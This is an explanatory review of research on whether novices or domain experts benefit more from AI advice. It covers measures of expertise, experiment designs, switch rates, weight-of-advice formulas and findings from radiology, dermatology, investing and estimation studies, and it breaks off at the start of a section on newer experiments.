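# Prior domain knowledge and who benefits from AI advice

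## What counts as benefiting from AI advice, and who is a novice or an expert?

AI advice is an answer that an AI system proposes to a person who is free to reject it, such as a reading of an X-ray, a forecast, or a judgment about whether a hotel review is fake. The people who receive it differ widely in domain knowledge, which here means knowledge of the question's subject, such as radiology or tax law, and not knowledge of AI. Since at least the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people take advice from one another, and researchers in computing, medicine and economics have since run similar experiments with AI as the adviser. Much of this work bears on whether people with the least domain knowledge benefit most from the advice.

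Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, sum up the prevailing view of how the two groups behave: experts stick to their own judgment even when the advice is better, and novices go along with advice even when it is bad. Medical reviewers often add that beginners have the most to gain. According to a review from May 2026, *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, trainees, junior doctors and emergency physicians generally improved more with AI than experienced radiologists did. Put together, this makes a claim with three parts, any of which could be true without the others:

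- Novices gain more than experts when the AI is right.
- Novices lose more than experts when the AI is wrong.
- Experts discount correct advice that they should have taken.

Studies disagree about whether experts or non-experts benefit more from AI advice. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Nine of these found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. The disagreement probably comes partly from medicine itself and partly from differences in whom researchers call an expert and what they count as a benefit.

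### Four yardsticks of expertise

The simplest way to separate experts from novices is by job title. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine diagnose the same eight chest X-rays with advice, and treated the radiologists as the experts. The radiologists were more accurate on average, but some of the other physicians outscored some radiologists. 13% of the radiologists and 4% of the other physicians got every case right, while 3% of the radiologists and 28% of the others got half or fewer right.

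Years of practice are nearly as easy to collect. The cancer-imaging review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* groups readers into those with under five years of practice, five to nine, and ten or more. Thirteen studies had usable data on individual readers, but many of them had only one reader in a band, so a single doctor represented everyone at that career stage.

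A more direct measure is unaided accuracy, the share of questions a person gets right without advice. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* uses this measure and finds that people with low baseline ability improved more with AI. At any given level of ability, people who were calibrated, meaning they judged their own ability accurately, benefited more from the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues instead measure how expert people think they are, reasoning that feeling competent makes people unwilling to defer.

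These measures can rank the same people quite differently. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and each other to do, then answered factual questions from their own field. Peer ratings correlated with years of experience (0.49 to 0.84) and more strongly with self-ratings (0.68 to 0.94). But highly rated participants were not reliably more accurate in any of the workshops. Each workshop asked only five to ten questions, too few to measure accuracy well, so the true link may be stronger than the one observed. Still, the result is a reason not to treat self-rated expertise as a measure of knowledge.

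Other studies have similar findings but differ on which credential matters. In the natural-resources study *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and their accuracy was not related to title, affiliation or age. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people judged whether wounds showed maceration (skin softened by moisture). Their accuracy was associated with formal qualifications and self-confidence, but not with years of work. Years of experience were associated with accuracy among the radiologists studied by Gaube and colleagues.

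One reason the rankings can differ is that people learn best from practice when feedback is quick and clear. Burgman and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who learn within days whether they were right. Many professionals never find out. Another reason is that a professional title covers a whole field, while an experiment tests only a small part of it. Differences in skill among trained people may also be too small for a few dozen questions to detect.

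Measured accuracy has a trap of its own. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for anything that would predict which of 140 radiologists improved with AI on chest X-rays. Years of experience did not, and neither did a chest specialism or familiarity with AI tools. Unaided skill did not reliably predict the improvement either, provided they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. When they used the same patients for both, a strong pattern appeared in which the weakest radiologists seemed to gain most. Luck produced it. A radiologist who misreads a case by bad luck looks unskilled on that case, and will probably do better on the second reading with or without AI, so the luck turns up in the data as a benefit. Any finding that the least able gain most needs this check. (Yu and colleagues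 compared professionals with one another, so their result leaves open what happens between a radiologist and a layperson.)

### Answering first, or seeing the advice first

Experimenters also have to decide when to show the advice. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call a design sequential if participants answer before seeing the advice, and concurrent if they see the advice before answering.

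A trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is typical of the answer-first design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. Participants read a profile of a person, predicted one of two outcomes and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Then they saw the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and picked out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this kind of design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Four used the advice-first design, and some used both. They also found that 20 of the 22 tested lay users or crowd workers, so this literature provides much more evidence about novices than about experts.

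Two answers to every question let the researcher see what the advice changed. On a yes-or-no question, a person and an AI can disagree in only two ways:

- The person is wrong and the AI is right. Switching repairs the error. Keeping the wrong answer is *underreliance*.
- The person is right and the AI is wrong. Keeping the right answer is the correct response. Switching is *overreliance*.

The *switch rate* is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, and it needs counting separately for each kind of disagreement. Write s_R for the rate when the AI is right and s_W for the rate when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the same quantities under other names: their "relative AI reliance" is s_R, and their "relative self-reliance" is 1 − s_W. They leave out the cases where person and AI agreed from the start,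 since nobody can tell from those whether the advice did anything. (For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice instead, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the AI's.)

Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed instead use an older scoring method, which counts anyone who ends up sharing the AI's wrong answer as over-relying, even if they would have been wrong anyway. This matters a good deal when comparing novices with experts, because novices are wrong on their own more often, and the older method counts some of those errors as over-reliance.

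The weakness of the answer-first design is that committing to an answer changes what people do next. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis. With 19 participants the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction suggests that an answer-first experiment may make professionals look more stubborn than they would be at work. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, also worry that people anchor on their first guess, and add that in many real workflows nobody decides independently before seeing the AI's output.

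The advice-first design is closer to those workflows, but it doesn't record the doctor's answer before the advice. If a doctor and the AI agree, the doctor may have followed the advice or may have reached the same diagnosis alone. Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, but some of those physicians might have missed the same cases without advice. Their experiment had no condition without advice, so they could compare right advice with wrong advice, but could not compare either with physicians working alone.

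Adding a no-advice condition partly solves this problem. Researchers can then measure how much right advice raises average accuracy and how much wrong advice lowers it, but they still cannot see which answers changed. Tejeda and colleagues had 60 people sort noisy images into 16 categories, in alternating blocks with and without AI help. They used the unaided blocks to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty, then inferred how often each person switched answers in the assisted blocks. The inferred behaviour closely resembled what they observed directly in 75 other people who answered before seeing the AI's advice.

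### Gains minus losses

With both switch rates in hand, a short formula gives the net effect of the advice. Let h be a person's unaided accuracy and a the AI's accuracy, and suppose that the AI's errors are independent of the person's, so that the AI is no more likely to fail on the questions that defeat the person than on any others. Then, for a yes-or-no question,

**gain = a(1 − h)s_R − (1 − a)h·s_W**

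The first product is the share of all questions on which advice turns a wrong answer into a right one, which requires the AI to be right (a), the person to be wrong (1 − h), and the person to switch (s_R). The second product is the share on which advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, which requires the AI to be wrong (1 − a), the person to be right (h), and the person to switch (s_W). Questions on which the person and the AI agree add nothing to either product, assuming, as Tejeda and colleagues also do, that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

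In the formula, novices have a larger 1 − h, so right advice can correct more of their errors even if they switch no more readily than experts. They also have a smaller h, so they have fewer right answers for wrong advice to spoil. If novices do lose more, they must switch to wrong answers much more often than experts do.

Final accuracy alone does not show any of this. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and a person who follows half its recommendations at random, which gives an accuracy of 50%. Two kinds of explanation could each raise that to 60%. With one, the person follows only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the other, the person follows 90% and is wrong to override the other 10%. For this reason, researchers now often report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*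 (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, so the overall improvement is not evidence that they got better at spotting errors.

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues provides a rough check of the formula. About 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, first alone and then with AI advice. In the group that received advice without explanations, unaided accuracy was 55.5%, s_R was about 0.30 and s_W about 0.28. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the experimenters had picked the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. For this group, the formula gives a loss of 1.2 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 1.6. For the participants who also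 saw explanations, it gives a gain of 0.7 points, which is in the right direction but well below the measured 2.5. If the AI had its normal 86% accuracy and the group without explanations kept the same switch rates, the formula would give that group a gain of about nine points instead of a loss. The same behaviour can therefore help or harm, depending on how often the AI is right. The break-even accuracy is the AI accuracy at which the net effect changes sign.

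### An invented novice and expert

These invented numbers show how the parts fit together. An AI is right 80% of the time. A novice working alone is right 60% of the time, and switches to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements when the AI is right and 70% when it is wrong. An expert working alone is right 85% of the time, and switches in 50% of disagreements when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong.

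| Invented example | Unaided | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Overall with advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (h = 0.60, s_R = 0.8, s_W = 0.7) | 60% | 92% | 18% | 77.2% | 80% |
| Expert (h = 0.85, s_R = 0.5, s_W = 0.2) | 85% | 92.5% | 68% | 87.6% | 80% |

Over 1,000 questions, advice corrects 256 of the novice's wrong answers and makes 84 right ones wrong, a net gain of 172. It corrects 60 of the expert's wrong answers and makes 34 right ones wrong, a net gain of 26. All three parts of the claim hold for this pair because of the numbers used, and may not hold if one number changes. If the novice took up wrong advice as rarely as the expert (s_W = 0.20), the novice would lose 24 right answers, compared with the expert's 34. The novice loses more right answers than the expert only if the novice's s_W is above roughly 0.28.

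How much experts seem to discount advice also depends on whether one measures the *rate* of underreliance or the *number* of uncorrected errors. When the advice is correct, the expert keeps half of their wrong answers and the novice keeps a fifth, so the expert's rate is much higher. But the expert has far fewer wrong answers to begin with, so the number left uncorrected is about the same, at 60 per 1,000 questions for the expert and 64 for the novice.

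*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between how often people follow the AI and how well they tell good recommendations from bad. The novice follows 80% of good recommendations and 70% of bad ones, while the expert follows 50% and 20%, so the expert follows less often but discriminates better. In practice, people and AI also tend to err on the same questions, since a blurred X-ray can mislead both doctor and AI. This overlap removes equal numbers of answers the AI could correct and answers it could spoil. If person and AI are wrong together on 5% more of the questions than chance would produce, the expert's net gain drops from 2.6 points to 1.1, while the novice's drops only from 17.2 to 16.7.

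Who benefits depends on the comparison. Both the novice and the expert do better with the AI's advice than unaided, and the novice gains much more. With the advice, the novice still scores 2.8 points below the AI alone, while the expert scores 7.6 points above it. Schoeffer and colleagues reserve the term complementarity for beating the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues require a result better than both the AI and the unaided person, which the expert achieves and the novice does not. An employer deciding whether to give the novice the tool should compare the novice's scores without it (60%) and with it (77.2%), but one deciding whether the novice should be able to overrule it should compare 77.2% with the AI's own 80%.

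## How does knowledge change the weight people give to advice?

On a yes-or-no question, a person either switches to the advice or doesn't. With numerical estimates, a person can also move part of the way, and the answer-first (judge-advisor) design lets researchers measure how far. If i is the initial estimate, a the advice and f the final estimate, then

**weight of advice = (f − i) / (a − i)**

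A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it outright, and 0.5 means they averaged their own guess and the adviser's. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives a sample question in which a participant guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and sees that an adviser guessed 1830. If the participant settles on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser, a weight of 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so the two guesses were wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions, and their average would have been less than two years out.

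The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it is hard to interpret when the final estimate falls outside the range between the two (in Yaniv's first experiment, it fell inside more than 95% of the time). An average weight can also hide large differences between cases. The mean in that experiment was 0.27, but the weight was about 0.3 or less in 58% of cases and 0.7 or more in 22%, so people mostly stayed near their own answer and sometimes moved close to the adviser's.

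### The founding experiments

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task. In a later test session, they replaced feedback on participants' performance with advice. Participants shifted their judgments about 20–30% of the way towards the advice. They took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the difference in experience. But even experienced participants took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as a reluctance to reject help completely. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, perhaps to share responsibility for them.

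Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this favouring of one's own view *egocentric discounting*. Their participants gave good advice more weight than poor advice, but discounted both. They formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and advisers seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one. In one experiment, participants still favoured their own estimates even though they saw the correct answer after each question and could have tracked how accurate they and their advisers were.

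Yaniv (2004) directly tested whether knowledge affects the weight people give to advice. In three experiments, students estimated the dates of historical events from the last 300 years, saw another estimate of each date and then gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. Yaniv split each group at the median error of their first estimates and counted the half with smaller errors as more knowledgeable.

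The experiments differed in where the advice came from. In one, the computer drew it at random from other students' estimates. In another, it chose other students' estimates that were a small, medium or large distance from the participant's own. In the third, it created the advice by raising or lowering the participant's own estimate by 15 to 75 years.

| Source of the advice | People | Weight: more knowledgeable | Weight: less knowledgeable | Error in years: more knowledgeable | Error in years: less knowledgeable |
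|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random student | 30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 46.3 → 38.9 | 66.0 → 50.7 |
| Student chosen by distance | 48 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 35.4 → 33.2 | 63.5 → 46.7 |
| Own estimate, shifted | 76 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 52 → 49 | 81 → 79 |

(The weights in the last two rows are averages over the three distances.)

The more knowledgeable half of participants gave less weight to advice in all three experiments, although the difference was borderline with the made-up advice. The gap was widest for advice that was far from the person's own estimate. When the advice came from real students, the more knowledgeable half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice near their own estimates and 0.17 to advice far from them, while the less knowledgeable half gave 0.44 and 0.49. Yaniv suggests that people whose guesses are usually close to the truth take a large disagreement to mean that the adviser is wrong, while people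 whose guesses are often far off take it to mean that they are wrong themselves.

The less knowledgeable also gained more from other students' advice. When the computer chose advice by distance, their error fell by about a quarter, compared with 6% for the more knowledgeable. They also gained more when advice was drawn randomly, but that difference was small enough to be chance. Some of the extra gain may be luck, because Yaniv measured knowledge and improvement on the same questions, a problem that Yu and colleagues demonstrated with radiologists.

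### The best weight

Giving advice little weight is reasonable if the advice is poor. Whether a weight of 0.20 or 0.33 is too low depends on how accurate the person's own estimate and the advice are, and on how strongly their errors are correlated.

Suppose that both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are not too high or too low on average. Let σ_s be the typical size of the person's own error (its standard deviation), σ_a the typical size of the adviser's, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0, and if they always rise and fall together, it is 1. A person who gives the advice weight w ends up with an error equal to (1 − w) times their own error plus w times the adviser's. The average square of that error is

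(1 − w)²σ_s² + w²σ_a² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_sσ_a

As w rises from 0, this usually falls, reaches a minimum and rises again. At the minimum its slope is zero, so differentiating with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives

**w = (σ_s² − ρσ_sσ_a) / (σ_s² + σ_a² − 2ρσ_sσ_a)**

If the errors are independent, this simplifies to σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_a²), so the best weight depends only on how the person's accuracy compares with the adviser's. The table uses invented numbers, with the adviser's typical error fixed at 10. The last column shows what happens to people who give the advice a weight of 0.3, roughly the weight Harvey and Fischer's and Yaniv's participants gave it.

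| Person | Own error | Correlation | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20 | 0 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 14.3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Top expert | 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Novice | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Expert | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Top expert | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

With independent errors, a weight of 0.3 leaves the novice with an error of 14.3 when 8.9 was possible. The expert has an error of 7.6 when 7.1 was possible. Both are equally stubborn, but it costs the novice about ten times as much. One reason is that the novice's weight is much further from the best one. The other is that the novice and the adviser disagree by more, so each step short of the best weight leaves a bigger error. (In squared error, the loss is the square of the distance from the best weight, multiplied by the average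 squared gap between the two estimates. For the novice that is 0.5² × 500 = 125, and for the expert it is 0.2² × 200 = 8.)

Few people know these quantities, so few can calculate their best weight. Taking the plain average is a fairly safe substitute. It would lower the novice's error to 11.2, which is worse than 8.9 but much better than 14.3, and it is the best policy for the expert.

Advice is less useful when its errors are correlated with the person's own, because it adds less new information. If the person and the adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice stays at 0.5 whatever the correlation, but there is less to gain. The expert's error falls from 10 to 7.1 when the errors are independent, but only to 8.7 when the correlation is 0.5. If one of the two is more accurate, correlation moves the best weight towards that one. At a correlation of 0.5, the novice should adopt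 the advice outright and the top expert should ignore it. A top expert who gives it a weight of 0.3 increases their error from 5 to 5.6. At still higher correlations, the formula gives weights above 1 or below 0, and in practice the person should use the better estimate alone. *The Benefit of Additional Opinions* (Yaniv, 2006) also finds that the gains from combining opinions shrink as the opinions become more correlated or more biased.

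The made-up advice in Yaniv's third experiment is an extreme case of correlation. Each piece of advice was the participant's own estimate, shifted by some number of years and as likely to move away from the truth as towards it. The advice added no information, so its best weight under the formula is zero. Participants still gave it a weight of about 0.3, and their accuracy barely changed.

In the experiment with randomly drawn advice, the advisers' average error was 49.6 years. Assuming independent errors, the formula puts the best weight for advice at roughly 0.47 for the more knowledgeable half and 0.64 for the less knowledgeable half. The weights they actually gave it were 0.20 and 0.33. The more knowledgeable half was therefore right to give advice less weight than the other half did, but both gave it too little, by similar amounts. Since people who know more should give advice less weight,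 a finding that experts discount advice more than novices is not by itself evidence of bias.

Yaniv estimated the shortfall differently, by using the true dates to calculate the best weight for each question. The best weight averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 more than people gave. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut the more knowledgeable group's error by a further 1.1 years and the less knowledgeable group's by 2.6. These gains are small, and together they were not statistically reliable. Most of the benefit came from giving a second opinion any weight at all. But the advisers in this experiment were fellow students, not much more accurate than the participants. When the adviser is far more accurate than the person, as an AI might be for a novice, the formula implies that underweighting advice adds much more error.

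### Why people favour their own estimate

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the adviser's. Someone who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember a fact or two that supports that date, but has only the adviser's number, 1830, without the reasons for it. People who know more can recall more reasons for their own answer, so by this account they should discount advice more, and they did.

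Another explanation is anchoring. People start from their first estimate, adjust towards the advice and stop too early. A third is that people think they are better judges than others, much as most drivers think they drive better than average.

If people simply anchored on their first number, whatever they knew about the question, they would give advice the same weight whether or not it pointed towards the truth. In the experiment with made-up advice, they gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth, even though nothing on the screen showed which direction was right. More knowledgeable participants gave an average weight of 0.31 to advice that pointed towards the right date and 0.23 to advice that pointed away from it. For less knowledgeable participants, the figures were 0.37 and 0.32. Participants presumably remembered something that made the helpful advice seem more plausible,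 which fits the account based on reasons. Anchoring could still explain part of the discounting, but probably not all of it.

Yaniv rejects the explanation that people discount advice because they believe they are better than others. Such a belief should make everyone discount advice about equally, but participants' weights depended on how much they knew and how good the advice was. This argument seems right if the belief is equally strong in everyone, but less convincing if its strength varies with knowledge. People could overrate themselves by a similar amount at every level of knowledge and still know roughly where they stand relative to others, which would produce much the same weights. Yaniv also considers whether people stick to their first answer to avoid seeming inconsistent. That is unlikely to be the main cause here, since participants typed their answers in private, didn't have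 to justify them and earned money for accuracy.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, argue that people give advice too little weight in large part simply because they already have an opinion. They asked people to estimate the calories in foods from other people's estimates, and let only some of them form their own estimate first. The comparison helps in deciding whether to ask people for an answer before they see advice. But it can't show whether people favor their own estimate because they recall reasons for it or because they anchor on it, since a person with no estimate has neither reasons to recall nor a number to start from.

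Discounting advice may also be sensible outside the laboratory. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but points out that trusting people too readily can end very badly in everyday life. Advisers sometimes have something to sell, and a habit of caution that protects people from them might carry over to experiments where the adviser is an honest stranger. If so, we would expect people to discount less once they had good evidence that the adviser was reliable. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants did give better advisers more weight, but not as much as those advisers deserved.

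### When people who know more do worse

In Yaniv's experiments, more knowledgeable people took less advice than they should have but still did better than less knowledgeable people. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, found a case where the more knowledgeable did worse. Sieck and Arkes (2005) describe the experiment in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Participants took a quiz on the rules of baseball, then saw three players from each of 19 seasons and had to pick the one who had won that year's Most Valuable Player award. They had each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in, and team's position in the standings. The researchers also told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time.

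Participants who did badly on the quiz relied on this rule more than those who did well, and they picked significantly more winners. The knowledgeable participants were nonetheless more confident in their picks.

The likely reason is that the quiz measured the wrong kind of knowledge. A fan can know the rules of baseball without knowing how the voters chose in a given year, but that knowledge still gives the fan plenty of reasons to prefer one player to another. In terms of the formula, knowledge lowered the weight people gave to the advice without lowering their own error enough to justify it. Overriding the rule helps only if a fan is right more often than the rule when the two disagree, and apparently the fans were not. The same could happen wherever expertise in a field doesn't make people more accurate on the particular question, which is also why the earlier distinction between a professional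 title and measured accuracy matters.

Arkes and colleagues did not manipulate anyone's confidence, so their experiment can't show that confidence kept the fans from using the rule. Sieck and Arkes tested this with a different task. Participants used five facts about a prospective juror to judge whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide, and they could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time. They seldom consulted it, and their judgments were less accurate than the equation's. Telling them the right answers didn't reduce their overconfidence. In the last experiment, stronger feedback comparing their confidence with their accuracy did reduce it, and those participants then used the equation more and made better judgments. So overconfidence seems to be one cause of neglecting good advice, at least among students on an unfamiliar task.

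Doctors can neglect formulas too. Sieck and Arkes describe a formula for detecting acute heart disease that emergency physicians had to use while researchers were testing it. When its use became optional, physicians in the same emergency room applied it to only 2.8% of patients. This doesn't show that the doctors' knowledge was the reason, because there were no novices to compare them with. The extra work of using the formula or a sense of professional duty could explain the result just as well.

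Some kinds of knowledge make people more, rather than less, willing to use a rule. In *Education increases decision-rule use*, participants used a decision rule more after watching a video about decision-making rather than about the subject itself. The video explained the evidence on how to make predictions, including the finding that rules usually combine information better than people do in their heads. Subject knowledge and knowledge about advice may therefore have opposite effects, which makes it hard to predict how someone with a lot of both would respond.

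### Does AI advice show the same pattern?

The advisers so far have been people or simple formulas. People could weigh an AI's advice differently if they see it as more expert than a fellow student, or as less trustworthy.

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) measured how much weight people gave to advice from OpenAI's chatbot. Students read news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model, and estimated what proportion a human had written. They then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or another student, and revised their own. They gave more weight to ChatGPT than to their peers. In an additional experiment, they also gave more weight to linguistic experts than to peers, but the study's two rounds differed on whether experts or ChatGPT got more weight. Fu and Hanaki suspect that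 opinions of AI detection had changed between rounds. Accuracy improved mainly when the advice was good and students used it.

Students in the experiment were also more likely to move towards advice that was further from their first estimate, but those who moved covered a smaller share of the gap. A single average weight would hide these opposite effects of distance. This pattern is more informative than the ranking of the advisers, because GPT-4 is now an old model and people's opinions of AI have probably shifted again. The experiment also mainly compares advisers, so it provides little evidence on whether knowledgeable people weigh AI advice differently.

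A more recent experiment does compare people with more and less knowledge. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, and ranked them again. The researchers chose stocks that could defensibly be ranked in any order, and assigned the AI one of the six possible orders to argue for, regardless of the participant's view. The experiment mainly tested whether tailoring the AI's arguments to a person's circumstances makes them more persuasive, and found that it does. The analysis of expertise was exploratory.

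For that analysis, Rahman and colleagues compared 152 people who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors with 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. The distance between a person's ranking and the AI's ranges from 0 (the same order) to 4.

| After talking with the AI | Beginner or intermediate | Advanced or expert | Holds after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
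| Changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% | No |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 1.40 | 0.96 | No |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 5.14 | 4.29 | Yes |
| Gain in confidence (100-point scale) | 8.8 | 4.0 | Yes |

As in Yaniv's experiments, the less expert participants moved further toward the advice. The average starting distance across all participants was 2.65. If both groups started that far away, the less expert covered about 53% of the distance and the more expert about 36%, compared with Yaniv's 0.33 and 0.20. The higher figures here aren't surprising, since this AI argued its case over several messages, while Yaniv's participants saw only a number.

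But the evidence for a difference in behaviour is weak. Rahman and colleagues compared more and less expert investors on fifteen outcomes, and with that many comparisons a few differences will turn up by luck. The differences that remained after correcting for this were mostly in how people felt, with the less expert feeling more influenced and gaining more confidence. The other measures of ranking and investment choice pointed the same way, but they overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants also rated their own expertise, and in other fields such ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. Everyone in the sample had invested before, so the study included no true novices, which could have made the difference look smaller than it is.

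No ranking was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the less expert participants followed the AI's advice too readily or the more expert ones resisted it too much. The results do suggest that people who knew more about investing didn't have a lower opinion of the AI. The self-described experts rated the quality of its answers and the soundness of its ranking about as highly as the others did, and rated its honesty and ethics higher. This fits Yaniv's account, in which knowledgeable people discount advice because they have more reasons for their own views, without necessarily thinking poorly of the adviser.

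Repeated use may widen the gap. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the series went on, even though all of it was appropriate. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's recommendations with one's own judgment. Most judge-advisor experiments use a single round of estimate, advice and revision for each question, which would miss this effect, so the classic results might understate how much knowledgeable people discount an AI they use every day.

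## What happens to novices and experts when the AI is right, and when it is wrong?

Researchers can give people with more and less training AI advice that is right on some questions and wrong on others, then compare how they respond. These experiments directly test the first two parts of the claim, that novices gain more than experts when the AI is right and lose more when it is wrong. The most informative experiments also measure how each group performs without advice, but two of the best-known do not.

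### Experiments before 2025

In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, each physician got right advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice. The researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI, but this made no difference to their accuracy. Replacing right advice with wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among the radiologists and 38 among the physicians from internal and emergency medicine, so by that measure the two groups were equally vulnerable. But 42% of the other physicians erred on both cases with wrong advice, compared with 28% of the radiologists, so by this one the radiologists look better at resisting wrong advice.

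The two results are consistent because wrong advice lowered both groups' accuracy by a similar number of points, and the radiologists started higher. Among the radiologists, 28% got both of these cases right, compared with 17% of the other physicians, and everyone else got one of the two right. So with wrong advice, the radiologists were right about 50% of the time and the other physicians about 38%. With right advice, the figures must have been about 90% and 75%.

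The share of doctors who got both cases wrong is also a poor measure of how gullible individual doctors are, because results on only two cases depend heavily on luck. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of missing each case, about 25% would miss both, and 28% did. For the other physicians, the same calculation gives 39%, and the actual figure was 42%. These small differences give little sign of a distinct group of doctors who believe whatever advice they are shown.

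Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a clearer difference between levels of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

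| Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch and colleagues attribute the falls to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Some automation bias seems likely, since even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But without unaided scores, we can't tell how much of each fall the suggestions caused. The very experienced group's 26-point lead over the inexperienced group could come from resisting the AI, or from reading those mammograms better in the first place. When the suggestions were right, all three groups did about equally well. The inexperienced radiologists would probably have done worse than the others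 without AI, so right suggestions probably helped them more.

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier, larger experiment in which 302 people from 41 countries chose among seven diagnoses for images of skin lesions, first alone and then with an AI's help. More than half were board-certified dermatologists. When the AI gave a probability for each diagnosis, average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Less experienced people tended to gain more, but the correlation between experience and gain was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gains.

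In a follow-up with 155 people, Tschandl and colleagues altered the AI's output on some images to favour a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. The median change in accuracy was +9.5 points with the normal AI and −6.3 points with the faulty one. People at every level of experience were vulnerable, including specialists, even though a random wrong diagnosis should be easier to spot than an AI's natural mistakes, which often bear some resemblance to the correct diagnosis.

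### Six newer experiments

These early studies used either an old AI or no AI. Six experiments published since 2025 also compare people with different levels of training, and most of them measure what people can do without advice.

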